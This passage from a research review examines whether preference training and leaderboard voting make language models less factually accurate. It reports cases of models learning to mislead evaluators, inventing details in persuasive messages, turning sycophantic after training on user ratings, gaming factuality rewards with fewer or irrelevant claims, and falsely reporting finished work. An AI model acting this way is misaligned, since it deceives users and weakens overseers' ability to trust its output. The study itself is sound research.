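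The original data give the reply some support. The evaluators had three minutes, while an ordinary reader needs about 15 minutes to read 4,000 words. Even before RLHF, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model without the passage is therefore not very different from a very hurried reader.

That argument doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. Evaluators are often hurried, but a developer who wanted correct answers about a document would give the model the whole document. The human results are still valid measurements, since people did accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. But the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

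This criticism applies less to the programming experiment, where most of the problem descriptions were complete. Chandna and colleagues found that about 35% were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits.

### When evidence makes accuracy pay

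A judge who can search the passage creates a strong training incentive for accuracy even if they prefer the correct argument only 75% of the time, provided that their errors don't consistently favour the wrong side.

The model also needs a way to find the right answer to a new question. Even if a perfect judge taught it which answers were right in training, it would have to guess when its input lacked the relevant paragraph. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again, they withheld text from both the judge and the model, so their test doesn't show which restriction mattered more.

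A further experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that the judge's ignorance mattered in its own right. They replaced the flawed rewards with ones given only for correct answers. Correctness rose on both tasks, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators also accepted far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary RLHF. The paper doesn't specify whether the model saw the same shortened passages in this experiment. If it did, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy even without the full passages.

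Because the true-answer reward ignored the quality of the argument, the model's explanations on the reading questions were often unconvincing, and many evaluators answered that they weren't sure. A developer choosing between the two trained models by human approval might have picked the less accurate one.

Partial evidence has a more limited effect. In the programming task, each program was run to compute its reward, but a program that passed the two easiest tests and failed the other thirty or so earned as much as a correct one. This check weeds out programs that fail the easiest tests but gives the model no reason to fix those that fail only the harder ones. An evaluator who verifies only the first two claims of a long answer creates a similar incentive to get those claims right and merely make the rest look right.

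### Simulated customers, voters and social media users

Outside experiments, people who choose between messages usually have no source to check them against. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated three such audiences: customers reading sales pitches, voters reading campaign statements and social media users reading posts about the news. El and Zou then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the messages these audiences preferred.

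The model wrote two messages for each source, which was a real Amazon product listing, candidate's biography or news article. It had instructions to persuade but to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty characters, who each chose one of the two messages. The characters did not see the source, so they could not tell an invented product feature from a real one.

El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning is SFT on the messages that most of the characters preferred and the model's reasoning before each one. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting the characters' comments on both messages. Neither method uses DPO or a reward model, so any loss of accuracy comes from imitating the preferred messages.

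GPT-4o then looked for problems in messages about 1,024 new sources per setting. For sales, it flagged pitches that amounted to unfair or deceptive practice. For elections and social media, it flagged any number or quantity that did not appear in the source. The table covers text feedback, which produced slightly larger gains on average. The win rates are against the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini played every member of both audiences, using short character biographies for one and only demographic details, such as age and income, for the other.

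| Setting and model | Win rate, biographies | Flagged messages, before and after | Win rate, demographics | Flagged messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 57.8% | 1.2% → 1.2% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | 57.1% | 2.4% → 3.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 6.6% → 7.1% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 57.1% | 4.9% → 5.0% |
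| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 55.7% | 2.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 55.8% | 5.9% → 5.7% |

With the biographical audience, both win rates and flagged messages rose in five of the six cases. On social media, Llama's win rate rose, but its messages contained fewer invented numbers. With the demographic audience, win rates rose in all cases, but flagged messages rose clearly in only a few.

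The paper's headline figures make the increase in deception look larger because they are relative. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. The 6.3-point gain came from a different training method, and deception rose 5.7% in that run. For elections, the headline gain in votes comes from Llama and the headline rise in disinformation from Qwen. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same run.

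Qwen's social media posts with invented numbers rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, the only increase that is clearly too large to be chance by itself. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which reduces noise from the checking but not from the choice of sources. The pattern across the first audience is suggestive, but the results for the second audience weaken it.

The inventions can be small. After training with text feedback, the model praised a watch case's "soft and flexible silicone", though the listing didn't mention silicone and the untrained model hadn't mentioned the material. In a post about a bombing, a reported toll of at least 78 deaths became 80. That error would be flagged because it changes a number, but an invented quotation or motive in the same post would not be, so the disinformation figures are probably too low.

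El and Zou also tested one of the models, the trained Llama, on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which description would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share among the simulated customers, so the simulation predicted what persuades people, at least for sales. The test didn't measure whether the descriptions people chose were the misleading ones.

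### Political persuasion with human audiences

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

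The researchers also checked 466,769 claims that the models made. GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 and so counted as accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a method close to RLHF to make chatbots more persuasive. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N sampling with attitude change as the reward. They also tried SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

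| Change | Models | Persuasive effect, points | Share of claims that were accurate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information | Llama 3.1 405B | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

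The first row is the best evidence here that selecting replies for the human response they produce can lower accuracy, because it comes from a randomized comparison with real people and the model's weights didn't change. Accuracy fell slightly, while choosing replies this way substantially raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect, from about 6 points to about 9. The same method added only 0.63 points on average for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

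GPT-4o's much larger drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the two versions differ. They probably share the same underlying model and differ in post-training. The drop might come from preference optimization or from a largely unrelated change in data or style.

Persuasiveness was more closely related to the number of checkable claims than to rhetorical technique. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence. With that prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The facts-and-evidence prompt therefore roughly doubled the number of true claims per conversation, but raised the number of false claims from about two to about nine or ten.

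Accuracy also fell with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that this combination would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. It made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and the inaccurate share rose from 16.0% to 29.7%, which means about a third of the additional claims were inaccurate.

The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. Instructing Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. Both results fit the idea that people are persuaded by the amount of evidence, and that accuracy falls because a model asked for more claims soon runs out of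 ones it can get right.

If so, a model with more knowledge should be able to persuade without losing as much accuracy. Among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tuned for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, which fits this prediction. But size was a poor guide to accuracy among developers' own models, which differed in post-training. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for the much older GPT-3.5.

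SFT on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate, whereas imitating winning messages in the simulated markets usually increased the number of false ones. El and Zou trained each model on its own winning messages, including any details it had invented. Many of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used probably came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the Llama models may have learned to make more careful claims as well as more persuasive ones.

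## Evidence from public leaderboards and deployed chatbots

Wen and colleagues' general reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena), which uses them to rank models. The software developer Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by the site's scores, so developers have good reason to train models that win votes there.

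The ranking compares finished models that differ in size, data and training, so it can't show that preference training caused any model's errors. It can show whether the models people prefer are also more accurate.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both bad". Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives each model $m$ a single strength $\beta_m$ instead of scoring each answer. The published scores rescale these strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in the leading model's favor.

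On 22 November 2026, after 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. Two other Gemini 4 models followed, then Meta's Muse Wonder (1,512) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507). Anthropic held eight of the top fifteen places, Google four and Meta three. The differences at the top are small. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over second place corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons, and its 34-point lead over fifteenth place corresponds to winning 55%.

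The votes cover an unusual mix of requests. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. More than a thousand prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases, compared with 72.5% over the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues suspect that these choices were arbitrary, in which case they add noise without favouring any model. But because a reply to "hi there" has no facts to compare, some users may have voted for the friendlier reply, which would give friendly models a small, steady advantage.

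### Style control

In 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added style to the regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which gives four style features their own coefficients alongside the models' strengths:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalized. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so before normalization a 20-token gap is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length-controlled win rates apply the same idea to AI judges, but only for length.

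| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If length and lists are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong. An answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists wins only 50.8% of the time. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression omits length, so most of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for length or something correlated with it.

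These effects look small next to some reward models' almost constant preference for bold text, but those models were given pairs that differed only in bolding. A 56% win rate is still worth 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 34 points that separate first place from fifteenth.

| Model (2024) | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th → 4th | 2nd → 1st (tied) |
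| Claude 3 Opus | 16th → 10th | 14th → 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th → 6th | 4th → 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th → 11th | 4th → 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th → 18th | 5th → 13th |

Small, cheap models fell the most. This fits the idea that a small model can learn a large model's writing style more easily than its knowledge, but the evidence comes from only a handful of models.

The regression estimates the style coefficients largely from repeated contests between the same models. If model A's answers do better against model B's when they are longer than usual, the regression attributes the difference to length. As with length control, this can remove credit that a longer answer deserved. For example, LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis is observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

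The adjustment also misses some aspects of style, such as assertive wording, so any votes a model wins by never hedging still count toward its score. Like length control, it can't detect fabricated claims.

Style may also affect votes differently in other settings. Arena found this when it opened a leaderboard for models with web search in August 2025, and it ranked those models without style control while it studied the difference.

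### Checking the claims in Arena's answers

On 14 July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a ranking that measures false claims directly. It reasoned that people are slow to check facts, so their votes may not reflect factual accuracy.

Arena samples past battles at random and splits each answer into atomic claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "the current president is doing a good job". A system of search agents then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against claims with verified labels. Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims so far.

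| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles checked | about 130,000 | about 40,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Claims per answer | 5 | nearly 10 |
| Share of claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

Answers average roughly 0.65 false claims in the text arena and just over one in the search arena, although search answers are slightly more precise. The prompts also differ, because Arena automatically routes requests that seem to need the web to the search arena.

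To turn the checks into a ranking, Arena treats each checked battle as a second vote. Let $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ be the average probabilities that the claims in each answer are true. Answer A then receives this share of a win:

$$f = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{\tau}\right)$$

Arena chose $\tau$ so that these outcomes vary as much as the human votes do. It then finds the strengths that minimize a weighted sum of two Bradley–Terry losses, plus a small penalty on extreme strengths:

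$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\beta) + w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\beta)$$

The weight $w$ is 25% by default.

In the goalkeeper example, the short answer makes two claims, both true, and the long one makes five, of which three are true. If the agents are certain about every claim, the averages are 1 and 0.6, and with $\tau = 0.2$ the short answer gets 0.88 of a win. If two models always answer in these two ways and voters prefer the long answer 70% of the time, the long-winded model leads by 147 points on votes alone. With $w$ at 25%, the terse model's combined share of wins is $0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.88 \approx 0.445$, so the lead shrinks to 38 points. It disappears only when $w$ reaches about 34%.

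Arena says that at 25% a factually inaccurate model essentially cannot top the leaderboard. This is plausible at the top, where leads are small, though the example shows that it isn't true of every pair of models. By the same arithmetic, a model 26 points behind on votes would tie if it won about 61% of the factual comparisons.

Arena has separate rules for answers without checkable claims. If neither answer has any, the battle counts only as an ordinary vote. If just one answer makes claims, it ties when they are true in aggregate and loses when they are false in aggregate. An answer with claims can therefore never beat one without, whereas a careless voter tends to favor the answer that guesses. But the rule is also lenient, because if "false in aggregate" means an average below 50%, the long goalkeeper answer would tie with "I don't know" even though two of its five claims are invented.

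### Votes and correctness

Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between scores based on votes and scores based on facts. The models people prefer are, on the whole, barely more accurate than the others, and Arena describes the two scores as largely unrelated.

Training shifts probability among one model's answers to a single prompt, so its effect depends on the covariance among those answers, whereas Arena's correlation compares whole models. More capable models could be both better liked and more accurate even if voters comparing two answers to the same question slightly favoured the one with more made-up claims. Arena's data could settle this, since each checked battle has both a vote and a factual outcome.

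Most of the top models lose points as the weight on factual accuracy rises. This would happen even without a trade-off between popularity and truth. Models reach the top of the default ranking because they do exceptionally well on votes. If votes and factual accuracy are nearly unrelated, those models should be only slightly better than average on accuracy, so giving it more weight moves their scores toward the average.

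Accuracy differed only slightly between fields. Claims in mathematical tasks were most often true, those in software, medicine and science were reasonably accurate, and those about law and government were least often true. If undetected errors were the main problem, accuracy should be lowest where voters are least able to check the claims. Mathematics, software and law fit that prediction, but medicine doesn't fit it well.

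### Which models rise and fall

When Arena gives facts more weight, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain points or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models lose points or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 drop heavily. Most open models decline, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 preview do not.

Successive models from one developer are somewhat better to compare, because they probably have more in common. The table shows Arena's factual findings from July 2026 alongside the same models' places in the default ranking in November.

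| Model | Default rank | Factual accuracy according to Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 160th | Solid |
| Grok 4.1 | 69th | Much worse than Grok 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54th | Best of the Opus models until Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13th | Below Opus 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95th | From the most factual Gemini series |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24th | Below the 2.5 series |

In all three families, the later model is better liked and less accurate. The contrast is most striking between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which ranks far higher by votes even though Arena says its factuality "heavily regressed".

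Arena's account also singles out these cases, but accuracy improved in others. OpenAI's flagship models became steadily more factual while nearly every developer's vote scores rose. Grok's accuracy recovered in later versions, and Muse Spark 1.1 was much more factual than Muse Spark, though still behind other leading models. Vote scores and accuracy can evidently rise together. When they don't, a leaderboard doesn't show why. A new version may have different pretraining data, longer answers, a lower refusal rate or a different way of using its reasoning time, and any of these could change the number of false claims independently of preference training.

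### What the factual ranking leaves out

Arena keeps the factuality weight at 25% partly because its checkers are "very pedantic". Arena's help page *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) compares an informative answer that is 90% true with a brief one that is 100% true, and says that people would prefer the brief one only when the stakes were extremely high. A model could also score perfectly on facts by making no claims, and the human votes are meant to stop such a model from rising in the rankings.

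The score measures factual precision, the average accuracy of an answer's claims, so a long answer can score higher than a short one even if it contains more false claims.

The ranking also covers only claims about the world that a web search can check. If an assistant reports "I ran all tests and they passed" when it ran none, a web search can't show that the claim is false. Arena calls this hallucination and treats it as a broader and harder problem. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index to detect unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of completion in sessions where models work as agents.

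Like VeriScore, the checkers may also reject true claims. The help page's example of incorrect information is that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, which has been its correct height since a new antenna was added in 2022. Calibration can correct the average probability without fixing the verdict on any particular claim. Scores that give more weight to facts also tend to be less certain, because Arena has checked far fewer battles than it has votes.

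### Llama 4 and the audit of votes

Tuning a model for votes can raise its arena rank considerably. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the arena, which placed near the top, but released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. In November 2026, the released Maverick ranked 260th. Age explains only part of that, because a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 still ranked 101st.

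Surge AI, a company that sells human data labelling, says that when asked for the time, the tuned version produced bold text, emojis and several bulleted options instead of a simple answer. The two Mavericks were more alike than most pairs of models on the leaderboard, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that a developer can gain votes through presentation. It doesn't show that accuracy fell, because a ranking by votes doesn't measure accuracy.

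Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have caught this error with simple arithmetic, since the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

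The examples are persuasive, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. If voters chose at random between two answers, a careful reviewer would disagree with half of their votes. Arena's votes as a whole can't be random, because they put recent models hundreds of points above those of 2023. But disagreement would also be high in a sample full of close contests, where sensible people differ. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in concluding that unpaid volunteers make poor judges, and it gives no measurement to support its claim that voters skim for two seconds.

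The site now has some quality control, although Surge AI says it has none. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in July 2025 Arena strengthened its filters for over-represented prompts (about 10% of votes) and for attempts to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%). In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous patterns. It also began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. Since May 2026 it has corrected for two further biases in votes from ordinary chats, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the earlier replies.

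These measures address manipulation and random clicking, but a voter who reads quickly, always prefers the fuller answer and never looks anything up would pass every filter. Arena built the factual ranking because votes may miss errors, so it and its critic disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Arena still defends rewarding style, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job.

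### Feedback from a chatbot's own users

Developers also collect ratings directly from their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to agree with people. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users who tried it before release seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. User feedback thus favoured a model that OpenAI itself judged to be worse. However, the main fault was flattery rather than factual error, and OpenAI had changed several things at once.

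The best sources on errors in ordinary use are organizations that question deployed chatbots. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about each dubious claim it was investigating, just before it published its article. It used three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and found 39 major errors in five months, counting an error once even if several models made it. Grok made 23 of the 33 errors that were made before Full Fact published its article on the claim, and ChatGPT made nine.

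Some of the errors were very specific. Shown a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT said that it matched footage from an Israeli news outlet, and gave a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv. As with the goalkeeper's cup final, this kind of detail makes an invented answer look researched.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of answers it collected, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. The questions were also harder than most, since each concerned a claim that was already misleading people and that no fact-checker had yet publicly debunked. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer interfaces rather than the consumer products, and Google added that its models were out of date. Google said that when it later put the same claims to the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. That retest was easier because Full Fact's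 articles were online by then.

OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. About four fifths of the errors before publication concerned pictures or footage. If the models couldn't open the links, they were describing material they had no access to. That explains the mistakes but doesn't excuse them, because the correct response was to state that the material was inaccessible.

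Full Fact's follow-up was more systematic. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and grade the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks and 22 questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. These errors concern law and government, the field in which Arena also found the most false claims. The faulty answers also lacked caveats, which reward models tend to penalize.

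Other audits do report error rates, though not for typical questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims from the news in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, said in February that leading models still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". None of these audits compares a chatbot with a version that lacks preference training, so they can't show whether that training caused the errors.

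In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The claims were different from those in January, so the contrast with the 28% doesn't show that chatbots had improved.

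## Attempts to reward facts without losing preference wins

A training experiment, unlike a leaderboard, can show what made a model less accurate if researchers change only one part of the reward. If accuracy recovers, that part was causing at least some of the loss. Label flipping and the fact-based pairs in *FLAME* were tests of this kind. Other researchers have rewarded models for checked facts, removed style from the reward, or rewarded honest statements of confidence.

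### Ranking answers by their facts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, kept DPO and changed only the source of the labels. They sampled several short biographies or medical answers for each prompt, scored them with FActScore, and labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. In a second version, which needed no reference text, they turned each claim into a question, had a small Llama model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one.

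| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims | Medical: true claims | Medical: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on FActScore labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on model-confidence labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

DPO with labels based on facts cut false claims by half or more. It also increased true claims, slightly on medical questions and more in biographies. DPO therefore does not inherently reduce accuracy. Human checkers confirmed the gain on Llama 1, where the share of true claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

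The main results include no win rate, but there are signs that the tuned models might have lost some comparisons. GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama 1 less conversational than its SFT version on 77.5% of 40 questions, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

Labels for whole answers still reinforce any false claims in the winner. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had an automatic annotator mark each sentence as true or false, and then minimized

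$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\!\!\sum_{\text{true } s \,\in\, y_w}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \;-\; \beta\!\!\sum_{\text{false } s \,\in\, y_l}\!\!\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\Big)$$

where each sentence's probability depends on the prompt and the text before it. The loss skips false sentences in the winner and true sentences in the loser. If the long answer about the goalkeeper won, training would make the birth year more likely and give the cup final no direct push.

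On test questions similar to the training data, 49.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences were correct before training. Ordinary DPO on fact-ranked pairs raised this to 68.4%, and DPO with the mask raised it to 77.5%. The annotator that produced these scores had also labelled the training data. FActScore, which was not used to label that data, gave 19.4%, 23.4% and 25.6% respectively. Most of the gain came from ranking answers by their facts, and the mask added about two points on FActScore.

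Some of the improvement came from making fewer claims. On biographies, which were absent from the training data, precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4% and false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per answer, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues also tried winners that the model had written with access to a reference document. The share of correct sentences then fell to 39.4%, below that of the untrained model. *FLAME*'s pilot had the same result. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the mask was meant to keep false sentences in the winners from being reinforced, so wrong labels are an even less likely explanation.

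### How models game a reward for accuracy

These experiments used fixed sets of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and can discover shortcuts that no fixed set contains. The usual algorithm is now GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

A model's simplest shortcut to a higher factuality reward is to make fewer claims. Suppose an answer earns 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. An answer with twenty claims then earns the reward 36% of the time, compared with 77% for an answer with five. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a reward of this kind. The share of fully supported answers nearly doubled, from 21.4% to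 41.2%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to close this shortcut and others. It uses a faster version of VeriScore. If $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that web searches support, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer beats the untrained model's}]$$

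The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, so a response whose only claim is correct scores just 0.5. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards winning a comparison that Llama 3.1 8B judges during training. For the final win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model with the original Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are averages over six sets of factual prompts.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
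|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

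GRPO on precision alone didn't shorten these answers, perhaps because one false claim lowers the reward by only a fraction. Instead, the model raised its reward by giving less relevant answers, and the detail term made this worse. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored very well on both precision and detail. GPT-4o rated such answers poorly, which seems fair, so a falling win rate here partly reflects a real defect that the factual measures didn't capture.

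Adding the preference term to precision raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. The resulting model still beat the original on all three measures, but its win rate didn't closely track its factual accuracy. On the prompts from Factory, a set of hard questions, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and true claims from 7.8 to 20.2, yet GPT-4o chose the trained model only 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the older Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ won 68% of comparisons, although its precision was 38.3%, against 51.4% for the older model. No human judges evaluated any of these answers.

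Wang and colleagues replaced the general reward for detail with a checklist. Two language models listed the key points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third merged the lists. Their best-balanced reward weights full support at 0.5, coverage of the key points at 0.4 and beating the untrained model's answer at 0.1.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points (0 to 1) | Claims | Win rate |
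|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.4% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and preference | 30.8% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support and key points | 25.8% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, key points and preference | 27.3% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed open model on creative-writing prompts. These prompts involve few facts, so the column measures whether factual training makes other kinds of answers worse, not whether judges prefer more accurate answers to factual questions. Rewarding key points without checking facts produced the most wins and the fewest fully supported answers.

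The balanced reward also helped a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% and the win rate from 4.6% to 5.8%, while the number of claims fell slightly, from 19.4 to 17.8. But none of the rewards made up for missing knowledge. When the models wrote biographies from memory, almost all of the biographies contained unsupported claims, whichever reward was used.

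*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for facts with a preference reward model's score and a length penalty. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead lets the user choose the balance, by training a model on answers labelled with a target level of accuracy that the user can then set in the prompt.

### Removing length from the reward

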